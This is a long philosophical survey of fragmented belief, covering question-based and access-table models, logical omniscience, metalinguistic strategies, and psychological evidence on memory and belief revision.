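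Hoek then links belief to action as follows. If you believe A in answer to Q, then whenever you face a choice that raises Q, you will avoid any option that would turn out worse than some alternative in every world where A is true. The belief makes no difference to choices that don't raise Q. Tom's belief about spelling therefore guides his letter-writing, because its success depends on how to spell the word. The belief doesn't help him with the sphinx, because knowing how to spell one word doesn't settle how every possible reply would turn out.

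### William III and nuclear war

Stalnaker gave the best-known example of a belief that someone seems to lack because they can't ask the question it answers. William III, who ruled England around 1700, believed he could avoid war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war. But it seems wrong to say William believed he could avoid nuclear war with France, since he had no idea what a nuclear war was.

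The example is simpler if we treat William's belief as the belief that there will be no war. Three kinds of world matter, and we can treat each as a single world.

| World | What happens | Will there be a war? | Will there be a nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | England and France fight with nuclear weapons | yes | yes |
| v₂ | England and France fight without them | yes | no |
| v₃ | England and France stay at peace | no | no |

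If William's beliefs form a single set of worlds, that set contains v₃ but not v₁ or v₂. There is no nuclear war in v₃, so William believes there will be no nuclear war. This is closure under entailment again. Fragments don't prevent it, because the conclusion follows from a single belief.

William's belief can be treated as an answer to a question. The question of whether there will be a war has two cells, {v₁, v₂} for war and {v₃} for no war, and William's answer is {v₃}. The proposition that there will be no nuclear war is true in v₂ and v₃. It includes only one of the two worlds in the cell {v₁, v₂}, so it isn't an answer to William's question. It answers a different question, with the cells {v₁} and {v₂, v₃}. To have a view on that question, William would have to distinguish nuclear war from any other war, which nobody could do in his time. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the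 Web of Questions*, concludes that William had the belief about war but lacked the one about nuclear war.

The model also explains why the inference is effortless for us. Someone who can ask both questions together divides the worlds into three cells, {v₁}, {v₂} and {v₃}. If this person believes there will be no war, only {v₃} is left. On Hoek's account, anyone with a view on a larger question also has a view on every question that is part of it, just as anyone with a view about the date has a view about the month. The question about nuclear war is part of the three-cell question, so this person automatically believes there will be no nuclear war.

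Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence "William believes that he won't fight a nuclear war" is false. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, suggests a simpler model for such cases, in which the sentence is neither true nor false because William isn't aware of the question. But Mandelkern notes that some people hear it as plainly false. To get that result in Yalcin's model, we would have to give William a view on the nuclear question that leaves nuclear war open. This seems to misdescribe him, since he wasn't in any doubt about nuclear war. Hoek's model more easily makes the sentence false, because it treats William's beliefs as a set of question-answer pairs, and the set has no pair for this belief.

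A thinker can also overlook a question he is able to ask. In another of Stalnaker's examples, an absent-minded detective is sure that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. The detective has made up his mind if the cells are "the butler" and "not the butler", but not if they are "the butler", "the chauffeur" and "neither". Thinking about the chauffeur might make him less sure that the butler did it.

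Access tables can accommodate William's case, but less directly. If each row is a set of worlds, any row that contains "no war" also contains "no nuclear war", so the row test implies that William believed there would be no nuclear war. Elga and Rayo's preferred test avoids this result because William's table predicts too few of the dispositions relevant to that belief. He wouldn't have understood a question about nuclear war or reassured anyone who was worried about it.

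### Where tasks and questions come apart

Hoek objects that Elga and Rayo specify their conditions separately from what a person believes. We can explain why Mary eats beans every day by saying that she thinks they keep her healthy. If someone calmly sips a cup of tea, we can infer that they don't think it is poisoned. Hoek argues that we could do neither if beliefs guided people only in conditions unrelated to their content. On the question-based account, the content of a belief determines when it matters, so we know that Mary's belief will guide her whenever her choice depends on whether beans are healthy.

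The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about Lewis. In Egan's version of the story, when Lewis is on the train, he uses a map on which the street and the railway both run north-south. If you asked him there which way Nassau Street runs, he should say north-south, although on the street he would say east-west. On Hoek's account, Lewis must give the same answer to the same question wherever he is, so he should say east-west even on the train. He could still have all three of his original beliefs, because they answer different questions: how the street runs, how the railway runs, and whether the two are parallel.

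Hoek extends this requirement to questions that overlap. The capitals of Europe and the capitals of Asia both include those of Turkey and Russia, so a person with views on both questions must give Turkey the same capital each time. Elga and Rayo could easily describe a quiz contestant who says Istanbul when listing European capitals and Ankara when listing Asian ones, but Hoek has to treat that contestant as not even minimally rational. Hoek accepts that split-brain patients may really hold directly contradictory beliefs, but regards these cases as pathological.

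Yalcin imposes no such requirement, and one of Mandelkern's examples supports this looser view. Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and 550 other people have one each. If you are asked whether you think Susie will win, it seems reasonable to say no, since she will probably lose, but if you are asked who, if anyone, you think will win, it seems reasonable to say Susie. Whether Susie will win is part of the question of who will win, so Hoek's account doesn't allow someone to believe both answers. Hoek could reply that the second answer is only a guess, and Mandelkern leaves open whether such judgements just reflect mistakes about probability.

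People can also use different information for different actions even when the question stays the same. To turn a bicycle to the right, you typically start by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but most will say the opposite if you ask them how they turn. Riding well and explaining correctly both depend on the same question of which way to steer. Elga and Rayo can put contrary information in the rows for riding and explaining, but Hoek's principle implies that one answer should guide both.

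A defender of Hoek might reply that belief doesn't guide a cyclist's hands, and might say the same about D.F. and her card. That reply is harder to apply to Ron, a chess player whom Egan adapts from Stalnaker. Ron plays expertly while sincerely giving terrible advice to classmates who are playing their own games. Choosing a chess move is deliberate, and if a classmate's game reached the same position as Ron's, playing and advising would both depend on which move is best. Egan points out that because Ron does both at once, an index has to specify which behaviour a belief state guides, as well as the circumstances in which it does so.

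Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue that belief depends on circumstances in general, not only on questions. Their example is Chip, who can normally recall the security code on his debit card but can't when he is stressed or when loud music is playing, even though the question is the same. They compare belief to a match's disposition to light when struck, which depends on oxygen being present. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, similarly objects that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly.

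Chip may also be able to pick out his code in a multiple-choice test but not write it on a blank line. Hoek could treat the two tasks as different questions, since the multiple-choice test only requires Chip to distinguish the listed codes from one another and from everything else. The same reply seems to work for Lucille, who recognises the name Gretl but can't recall it. Whether the youngest von Trapp child was called Gretl is a smaller question than what her name was, and Hoek allows people to have an answer to the smaller question without having a view on the larger one.

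But Hoek's account implies that Lucille can't have even a partial view on the larger question, because a view on a question must include one's answers to its parts. If she ruled out even one name in answer to the open question, her view would also have to include that it was Gretl, and she would be able to say so. Yet she surely can rule out some names. If a quiz deducted points for wrong answers, she would say "I don't know" rather than "Winston". On Hoek's principle, a belief can explain that choice only if it answers a question that the choice raises, which here is the open question or a larger one.

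Hoek could say that the name Winston crosses Lucille's mind and she rejects it by answering a smaller question about that name alone. This is plausible, but she could judge the name Gretl just as well if it crossed her mind, and we still need to know why it doesn't. Unlike William, who couldn't distinguish nuclear war from other kinds of war, Lucille can distinguish Gretl from any other name. She fails because the open question gives her no cue for the name, and a partition of possible worlds doesn't represent cues. An access table records her failure as an empty row for the open question but doesn't explain it.

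## Does fragmentation explain why people miss what follows from their beliefs?

Unlike Lucille and Jack, who can't recall something they know, the chess player has every relevant fact in view and still misses the checkmate. Stalnaker wanted fragments to explain failures of deduction too, and held that deducing something means bringing separate belief states together.

Elga and Rayo developed this idea into a theory of rational choice in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. They begin with an example in which Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours to solve, and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It is clearly rational for Watson to read the note, though doing so takes a little extra effort.

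Standard Bayesian decision theory implies that Watson has nothing to gain from the note. The theory represents a person's confidence by numbers from 0 to 1, called credences, which must obey the laws of probability. It tells people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credences in them. On the usual reading, the laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, so the theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer.

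### Why obvious steps add up

We could fix this by letting credences break the laws of probability, but then we couldn't criticise someone who was more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Anyone who understands the word "and" should know better. Elga and Rayo prove that the natural compromise, requiring people to respect obvious entailments but not unobvious ones, is impossible for anyone with a single set of credences.

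Let q(A) be a person's credence in the sentence A. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, so the person should be at least as confident in B as in A. When q(A) ≤ q(B), the person respects the entailment. Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next. Someone who respects every step has credences such that

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), so the person also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard it is to see. Anyone who is 95 percent confident in the first line and only 50 percent confident in the last must therefore be less confident in some line than in the line before it, and so has failed to respect an obvious step.

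The proof applies to any theory that gives a person one number for each sentence, because it doesn't rely on possible worlds or the laws of probability. But it doesn't show that giving people several sets of credences is the only solution. Elga and Rayo acknowledge an alternative that restricts how a person's credences change over time.

### Ignorance about sentences

Elga and Rayo put a separate probability function (an assignment of credences that obeys the laws of probability) in each row of an access table. This isn't enough by itself to explain why people miss what follows from their beliefs, because the functions assign probabilities to sets of possible worlds. Each row therefore still gives every logical truth probability 1, just as each of Lewis's fragments contains every necessary truth.

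Stalnaker had proposed a way around this, known as the metalinguistic strategy. It holds that someone who seems not to know a truth of logic or mathematics really doesn't know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, gives the example of Ola, who doesn't know that 5,801 is prime. On this strategy, Ola doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. This fact about the sentence is contingent, since people could have used those symbols to mean something else. Each sentence has its own fact of this kind, so Ola can know some of them and not others, even though the possible-worlds theory recognises only one necessary truth.

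The strategy is harder to accept here than in Schwarz's example of the Fahrenheit scale, because Ola understands every symbol in the sentence. It also seems to change the subject from numbers to words. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) describe an objection of this kind by the philosopher Hartry Field. One person wrongly believes that a certain map needs more than four colours, and another that it is possible to trisect a 60-degree angle. The first reaches for coloured pencils and the second for a compass, and Field doubts that their attitudes to sentences can explain the difference.

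A defender can reply that representations other than sentences also carry information about themselves. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts an example from Rayo about a farmer buying fencing for a square field. She remembers how much fencing one side needs, and stops loading the cart when it holds four times as much. Her knowledge of geometry shows in how she compares a memory with what she sees, whether or not she can put that knowledge into words. This makes the strategy more plausible for practical skills, but it is less clear how the strategy would help with Field's mapmaker, whose mistake doesn't involve a practical skill.

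Even if we accept the strategy, it does not solve the problem of deduction, so Stalnaker needed fragments as well. He pointed out that a student can know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. These contingent facts entail that every theorem expresses a truth. If the student's beliefs form a single set of worlds, the student already knows this of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

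### What each condition must include

Elga and Rayo use both ideas. In some possible worlds, people use the symbol "&" differently, so that "S & W" is true even though "S" is false. A row of Watson's table can leave such worlds open without breaking the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo call the information that rules out these worlds "logical information", and require each row to include only some of it.

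How much it must include depends on which sentences are salient, meaning that the person has them at the front of their mind. In each condition, the person must have the information that "and", "or" and "not" work normally when applied to the salient sentences. Elga and Rayo prove that this is equivalent to requiring certain relations between credences. If A and B are salient, then in that condition:

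- P(not-A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B)

Suppose someone attends to "S" and to "W and R", but not to "R" by itself. This person must respect the entailment from "S and (W and R)" to "W and R", but needn't respect the one from "W and R" to "R". Elga and Rayo compare this to attending to a forest without attending to each tree, though they concede that "R" would probably be salient in a realistic case.

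This blocks the argument about long proofs, which works only if one set of credences respects every step. On the fragmented view, a person has to respect the step from A₁ to A₂ only in conditions where the relevant sentences are salient, and may be in a different condition when considering the step from A₂ to A₃. A person can be logically competent because the whole table covers every obvious step, even though no single row does.

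Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, who did not realise that his system was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902. Frege understood the system well, since he had invented it. On their account, each obvious inference in the system was available to him in some condition, but the information that the system implied Russell's contradiction was available only when the instance of his axiom that leads to it was salient.

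Under the fragmented choice rule, people should maximise expected utility according to the probability function for the condition they are in. Just before noon, Watson's function leaves the answer to Moriarty's problem open, so he should read the note. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan points out that this rule does not capture one way of being irrational. If you forget your promise to pick up your children from school, carrying on with your work may maximise expected utility given what you have in mind, but you should have had the promise in mind too.

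The local requirement is still quite demanding. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo an example in which a poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If the player's credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts, then to meet the requirement the player must immediately have a credence of 16/52 in "an ace or a heart". Many sensible players would have to stop and work that out. Elga and Rayo accept that their simple model is unrealistic here. Egan says everyone he knows would fail their test, and suggests it might be better to grade people's logical competence than to pass or fail them.

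### How Watson works out a bet

To show how thinking helps, Elga and Rayo imagine that one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At first, only the sentence as a whole is salient to Watson. Elga and Rayo construct a probability function for him that treats the truth of each sentence like the toss of a fair coin, except where his logical information rules something out, so his credence in the whole sentence is 1/2. The bet looks excellent to him, because he expects to win £50 on average for a £5 stake.

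But Watson decides to think first. Whenever he starts attending to new sentences, he gets a batch of logical information about them, and each row of his table conditionalises on it. This means that each probability function drops the worlds where the information is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add up to 1. Watson can proceed as follows:

1. He attends to "S" and "not-W". He now has the information that "S and not-W" is true exactly when both parts are.
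2. He attends to "S and not-W" and "S". If S is true, then "(S and not-W) or S" is true, and if S is false, both of its parts are false. So it is true exactly when S is.
3. He attends to "W" and "S", and then to "W and S". He finds that "not-(W and S)" is true exactly when W and S aren't both true.
4. He attends to "S and W" and "W". By the same reasoning as in step 2, "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
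5. He puts the results together. The whole sentence is true only if S is true, W is true, and they aren't both true.

Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three, as with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Every row of Watson's table now gives the sentence probability 0, so he declines the bet without needing new evidence about the weather. Each step gave him something to use in the next, much as a written chain of thought does for a language model.

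Egan asks why every row has to change. To turn down the bet, Watson only needs the new information in the row guiding him at the time. Having it available in every situation he might face would be a further achievement. Elga and Rayo themselves say that a more general model would probably update only some rows, and that they assume perfect memory to keep things simple.

### Choosing what to think about

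Watson could have accepted the bet at once or thought about the wrong things. Elga and Rayo apply the same choice rule to attending to a sentence as to any other option. Halfway through his reasoning, Watson could turn to a part of the sentence he hasn't analysed, go back to one he has just finished, or think about a childhood memory. If his current probability function makes it likely that only the new part will yield an insight, and he cares enough about the money, he should attend to the new part. If he keeps choosing like this, he will eventually find the contradiction.

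The rule risks an infinite regress. Deciding what to think about takes thought, so Watson would first have to decide whether that thought was worth the trouble, and so on. Elga and Rayo admit that they haven't solved this problem, and that at some point a person simply has to choose. They explain that Watson needn't calculate expected utilities himself, because a theorist calculates them to assess what he does. This makes the rule less demanding, but it doesn't explain how Watson comes to have sensible expectations about which parts of the sentence are worth thinking about. A beginner in logic might spend an hour on the wrong part and still count as rational, because that was the best choice according to the beginner's probability function.

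### Do the obvious steps still add up?

Bjerring and Tang argue that the problem remains in Elga and Rayo's account, because a person is still logically omniscient within each fragment. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives a simplified version of their objection. Suppose s₁ obviously entails s₂, and s₂ obviously entails s₃, but it isn't obvious that s₁ entails s₃. If a person has access to both steps in the same condition, P(s₁) ≤ P(s₂) ≤ P(s₃) in that condition. The person should therefore be able to tell that s₁ entails s₃.

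This is the argument about long proofs again, and it depends on the words "in the same condition". According to the article, there must be such a condition because both steps are obvious to the person. That doesn't follow, because Elga and Rayo require only that each step be available in some condition, and the conditions may differ. Being asked whether s₁ entails s₂ brings a different pair of sentences to mind than being asked whether s₂ entails s₃.

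Elga and Rayo's account of thinking recombines the two steps. Someone who has considered both questions has received both batches of logical information, and every row has conditionalised on both. This may be harmless with three sentences, since most people who had just considered both steps would see that s₁ entails s₃. But with fifty, it implies that anyone who has ever considered each step, perhaps years apart, will see that the first sentence entails the last. So Elga and Rayo can answer the simplified objection only by giving up either perfect memory or the claim that every row updates, and they have independent reasons to give up both.

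Bjerring and Tang's own example is harder to explain by fragmentation, because it involves only one fragment. Someone knows that s₁ and s₂ are true. Let s₃ be "s₁ and s₂", and let s₄ be "s₂ and (s₁ and s₂)". By the rule that any two truths can be joined with "and", s₃ follows from s₁ and s₂, and s₄ follows from s₂ and s₃. Bjerring and Tang ask how a person could have s₁, s₂, s₃ and the rule in mind and still miss s₄, which is only slightly more complex than s₃ and contains nothing new.

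Elga and Rayo's requirement gives a precise answer to at least part of this. If only s₁ and s₂ are salient, "and" must work normally in s₃, which joins them. It needn't work normally in s₄, because one part of s₄ is s₃, which isn't salient. Once the person attends to s₃ as well, the requirement covers s₄ but not "s₂ and s₄". It always stops one step beyond the sentences the person has in mind, so it doesn't cover every consequence. This seems about right for people, who can usually take one more small step from what they're already considering.

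But the answer works only if the person's information about the rule is limited to particular sentences. Bjerring and Tang show that omniscience about the rule's consequences returns if a single fragment contains all of the following:

- the information that each premise expresses a truth
- the rule in its general form, which here is that for any two sentences that express truths, the sentence joining them with "and" also expresses a truth
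- the information that the particular sentences fit the rule

A fragment is a set of worlds. In every world where these things hold, s₃ is true, and so are s₄ and everything else the rule yields. The person doesn't need to have s₃ available as a separate premise, or to have considered it. Bjerring and Tang point out that first-year logic students learn rules in this general form. It would be odd to deny that students can have this information just because the theory then makes them omniscient.

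### Someone with all the axioms in mind

Soysal makes a related objection by describing a single task. Ola wants to find out whether a sentence is true. She knows that two axioms are true, and that the sentence is true if she can derive it from them. She writes down the axioms and the rules, and explains that she is looking for a proof because whatever is derivable from them is true. The sentence is derivable, but she hasn't found the proof.

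For the objection to work, Ola's fragment must contain the information that both axioms are true and that anything derivable from them is true. On the possible-worlds theory, her fragment also contains the information that this particular sentence is derivable, because whether a string of symbols is derivable in a given system is a mathematical fact, and every fragment contains all mathematical facts. So on this theory, Ola already knows the sentence is true.

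Stalnaker would have to reply that Ola's premises aren't really in one fragment. Soysal thinks this is ad hoc, and she is right. The crossword solver, in a clear sense, can't access the word "dreamt", but Ola can access all of her axioms because they are on the paper in front of her. Chess players likewise still know the rules and the position while they look for a winning move. So keeping premises in separate fragments may explain why Egan's friend went upstairs during the power cut, but it doesn't explain Ola's failure or the chess player's.

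Elga and Rayo can give a better reply, which doesn't require separating the axioms. They can put both axioms in the row that is guiding Ola and hold that the row lacks logical information about sentences she hasn't thought of yet. They would then have to deny that the row contains the rule as a fact about all sentences. But they could still say that Ola believes the rule she has just written down, because by their preferred test, what she believes depends on her whole table, not on any one row. Ola will state the rule when asked, use it on sentences that come up, and object when someone breaks it. To do each of these, she needs only information about the sentences she has in mind at the time, including the sentence that states the rule.

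This is the best reply available to Elga and Rayo, and it isn't ad hoc, because they use the same test of belief for Frege, who could write down a general law without noticing its disastrous instance. But the row that guides Ola leaves open worlds where "and" works normally in the axioms but strangely in the thirtieth line of a proof, and Ola would say that she has no doubts about how "and" works anywhere. Elga and Rayo can answer that a low probability in one row isn't the same as a doubt, but then it is harder to see what these probabilities describe beyond what Ola is likely to do.

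Schwarz also points out that the chess player can easily combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fails with seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. Elga and Rayo could try to explain it by limiting how many sentences are salient at once, or by letting people forget earlier batches of logical information. That might well give the right results, but the explanation would then depend mostly on limits on attention and memory.

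### Limited access without divided belief

Those limits might fully explain why people miss what follows from their beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that people miss consequences because of how their minds process representations, and that we don't need to divide their beliefs into fragments to explain it. The article's main example is a machine that Stalnaker invented to illustrate fragmentation.

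The machine receives two whole numbers. One part, A, detects whether the first is odd or even, and another part, B, does the same for the second. Together, their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, since the sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd. But if nothing connects A and B, the machine can't act on this information. Stalnaker then adds a third part, C, which takes the results from A and B and gives one signal if they match and another if they differ.

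| First number | Second number | Sum | Output without C | Output with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | even, even | match |
| even | odd | odd | even, odd | differ |
| odd | even | odd | odd, even | differ |
| odd | odd | even | odd, odd | match |

Adding C provides a single output, "match", that occurs exactly when the sum is even, which no output does without C. The article therefore defines access in terms of behaviour. A system has access to information, in a given condition and for a given purpose, if it is disposed to make the relevant behaviour depend on that information in that condition.

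Adding C also makes the machine give the same signal for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so its output no longer shows whether the first number is even. Part A still detects this, but the machine as a whole can't act on it in any circumstances. A fragment, by definition, guides behaviour in at least some circumstances, so fragmentation doesn't explain why the machine can't access the information in A.

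Stalnaker accepted that not all inaccessible information is fragmented. Part A represents a number, so it also carries the information whether that number is prime. This information isn't fragmented, but the machine can't use it without further parts to compute the answer. Ola, too, seems to have all the information she needs in one place but still to have to work out what follows from it.

The article describes another machine to deal with Bjerring and Tang's objection. It receives two logical formulas and repeatedly applies an inference rule to the first. If it reaches the second formula before its time runs out, it outputs that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops. Suppose it has time to apply the rule three times, and it needs two applications to get from s₁ to s₂ and two more to get from s₂ to s₃. The machine will output both entailments, but it will stop before it gets from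 s₁ to s₃. Schwarz's observation about two or three facts and seven or eight is what we would expect from a thinker with a limit like this.

An access table could also describe the machine, so the machine doesn't refute Elga and Rayo. The machine considers one pair of formulas at a time, so each pair could have its own row, and the row for s₁ and s₃ would lack the information that one entails the other. The article's definition of access also mentions conditions, as a table does. The two accounts differ on whether the information in each condition must include everything that follows from it. On the processing account, it needn't, because a system has access to a consequence only after deriving it.

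This difference also appears outside logic. If Lewis has a fragment in which Nassau Street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it, that fragment also contains the belief that the railway doesn't run north-south, so he should act on that belief in some situation. The article objects that there might be no such situation. He might never agree that the railway doesn't run north-south, and might always head north or south to see more of it. Egan's version describes a man who does act on the consequences of each map, so the two accounts fit different people. The article concedes that we don't know which of them Lewis resembled.

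Soysal also replaces fragmentation with a limit on processing, and builds that limit into her definition of knowledge. To know something, a person must have the information and an algorithm that reliably uses it for the relevant tasks within reasonable limits on time, attention and energy. For example, someone might know that 1,001 is composite by factorising it quickly or by remembering a list of numbers divisible by 11. Ola has the information that her sentence is true, but she doesn't know that it is true because she would need months to find the proof.

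Soysal keeps the idea that what we know is a set of possible worlds. If the axioms and rules entail a theorem, the worlds where the axioms and rules hold are exactly the worlds where the axioms, rules and theorem all hold. So Ola, who knows the axioms and rules but not the theorem, awkwardly counts as knowing the conjunction of all three. Soysal accepts this but denies that it makes the sentence "Ola knows the basics and the theorem" true, because that sentence also implies that Ola can use the theorem. This view is consistent, but it means that we can't always infer what someone knows from ordinary reports of their knowledge.

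The processing account in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* is less complete. It has no general principle for which information a person must have access to, and for which purposes, to believe something. If we required access for every purpose, people would believe almost nothing. The article also stipulates how its machines work, while an account of human reasoning would need evidence about human minds. It cites a formal model by Solaki, Berto and Smets that specifies how much time, memory and other resources each rule of inference requires, and notes experimental evidence that some rules are harder to apply than others. Until we can measure these requirements for a person like Ola, we can say that the proof was too long for her, but we can't predict how long a proof she could have managed.

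## Is fragmentation an explanation or only a description?

Fragmentation has its own problem with prediction. If watching Lewis point is the only way to find out which map of Princeton he is using, the maps don't explain much. Norby thinks this is true of fragments in general, and that talk of fragments just figuratively redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Norby discusses a man called Magellan, who resembles Lewis in having three beliefs about his town's streets that can't all be true. On what Norby calls the classical view, people are disposed to reason and act as if their beliefs were true. Magellan can't do this, because nothing he could do would fit all three beliefs. A defender of fragments will say that Magellan acts on a belief only when the fragment containing it is active. Norby argues that this repair is empty:

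1. Someone who believes p acts as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active.
2. A fragment is active exactly when it guides what the person does.
3. For a fragment to guide what people do, they must be disposed to act as if everything in it, including p, is true.
4. So someone who believes p acts as if p is true whenever they are disposed to act as if p, among other things, is true.

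No behavior could conflict with the last line. Psychologists also speak of active knowledge, but Norby points out that they try to discover what activates it, and that people don't always use the knowledge once it is active. In that sense of "active", the law in the first line would be false rather than empty. The defender could instead replace "active" with a list of the real conditions in which people use each belief. Norby replies that all the predictions would then come from the list, and we could drop the fragments.

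The defender might claim only that someone who believes p acts as if p is true in some circumstances. That claim has some content, but it is also true of people who don't believe p. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. You are acting as if the tooth is gold in one circumstance without believing it, which Stalnaker calls acceptance. On the classical view, someone who believes p acts on it in a wide range of circumstances. This easily distinguishes belief from acceptance, but it is also why the view can't account for the Magellan case.

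This second objection works against Lewis's way of counting beliefs, on which you believe something if even one fragment does. It works less well against the test Elga and Rayo prefer, on which you must have enough of the dispositions we associate with the belief. If you were only going along with the remark about the tooth, you would give the police a different description and correct anyone who seriously asked.

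The first objection also proves less than it seems to. Although the law is empty, the claim that two particular beliefs are in the same fragment has content. If p and q are in one fragment, someone acting on p should also act on q when the occasion arises. For example, if Lewis is using his north-south map on the train, he should say that the street runs north-south too, and that prediction could be false. So fragments can explain something if beliefs become available in bundles. If each belief has its own conditions, Norby is right that a list of conditions would do just as well.

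### Memory cues and access tables

Norby's account of human memory suggests that beliefs don't fall into neat groups. Whether people retrieve a memory depends on how recently and how often they have retrieved it, and on whether something around them acts as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when shown the letters "Sal". These factors differ between memories, even within the same brain system.

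Psychologists widely accept that the brain has different systems for knowledge about animals and knowledge about tools, but Norby doesn't think fragments could be systems of this kind. Norby imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might bring the beliefs about octopuses to mind but not the one about arachnids. The boundary between this person's fragments would then fall within the animal system. Norby doesn't think fragments could be networks of associated ideas either, because two ideas can be closely associated in one context and not in another.

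Elga and Rayo can accept all of this, because access tables leave open how the mind stores information. But they then need another way to keep their account from being trivial. Egan points out that we could fit a fragmented set of beliefs to any behaviour if we could divide the circumstances as finely as we liked. Elga and Rayo, citing Norby, reply that the conditions in a good table must be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them reasonably systematically.

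Jack's table shows why coarseness helps. It has one row for being given an apartment number and asked for the name, whoever asks and whenever they do. So it predicts that he will be stuck tomorrow if a courier asks him who lives in 23-H. If he answers on a Tuesday, we could add a row for that Tuesday, but the new row wouldn't help us predict what he does on Wednesday. A coarse table therefore predicts behaviour as well as recording it. But "reasonably systematic" is a loose requirement, and a table that summarises someone's past behaviour well may still predict the next case wrongly. Elga and Rayo leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether some tables are just more useful than others.

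### Fragments as structures in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, take the opposite approach, treating fragments as real structures in which the mind stores information. The mind can access each fragment without the others, and people normally update only one at a time. They automatically revise their beliefs when two in the same fragment contradict each other, but not necessarily when the two are in different fragments. Several fragments can hold copies of the same belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast this with a single web of belief, in which all beliefs guide reasoning at once and the whole web adjusts when any part changes.

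They also propose rules for when a fragment becomes active. When you enter a new place, you open a new fragment headed by that place. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, you store it under Bar Bert, and you should recall it faster if someone reminds you of the café. To find something out, you search only the headings. You try the fragment for your present surroundings, then one headed by the topic, then one headed by something else you have noticed, and finally the largest fragment you have.

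Bendaña and Mandelbaum call these rules speculative, but the rules are the kind of thing Norby asks for, because they specify what activates a fragment without mentioning the behaviour it then guides. They also imply that beliefs come in bundles, since a reminder of Bar Bert should help you recall everything you learned there. But Egan suggests that the proposal may be hard to apply to Ron, the chess player who gives bad advice, because he uses two fragments in the same place at the same time.

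Bendaña and Mandelbaum support their view with experiments by other psychologists. In one, Hupbach and colleagues (2008) had people memorise twenty everyday objects and later learn a second set. Before learning the second set, some participants went back to the original room and were asked what they remembered of the first session. The others learned it in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded group tried to list the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't make the reverse mistake. The other group made fewer mistakes and made them equally in both directions.

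On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the reminder reopened the fragment for the first session, and the new objects went into it. The single web they describe doesn't explain why the mistakes ran in one direction. But cue-dependent retrieval fits the result about as well as separate stores do. The reminded group may have come to associate the new objects with cues from the first session, so that those cues later brought both sets to mind.

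In another experiment, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate things like the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Participants guessed again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially after three weeks. This suggests that people don't use everything they know each time, because if they did, a second guess should only add error. But they could get the same benefit by drawing a different sample from a single store each time, so this result also fits either explanation.

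Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most striking example is harder to fit to their rules. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth told some participants that this was wrong. Ten minutes after the last message, the participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Ninety percent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas, although over 90 percent recalled the correction when asked.

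Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the original message went into a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction went into another. But the two messages were on the same topic, and participants read them one after the other, presumably in the same place. The rules about headings would seem to put both in one fragment, where the contradiction should have triggered a revision. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say there are many ways to fill in the details, and mention the short time between the messages as another possible reason for a new fragment. If a gap that short can open a new fragment, their theory can accommodate almost any result. The experiment fits either separate stores or cue-dependent retrieval, since a question about causes may be a better cue for the paint than for the correction.

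It may not be possible in general to tell these two explanations apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum define stores partly by patterns of access, so they see no important difference between two databases, only one of which is accessible at a time, and one database that can only be half searched. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell poor searching from poor organisation. Their view is therefore closer to Elga and Rayo's than it first appears. We can still test whether information becomes available in bundles, and whether anyone can predict when it will.

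### The same fire under two names

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread. Fires tend to move uphill and with the wind, so a slope and a downhill wind drive a fire in opposite directions. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when wind and slope were opposed.

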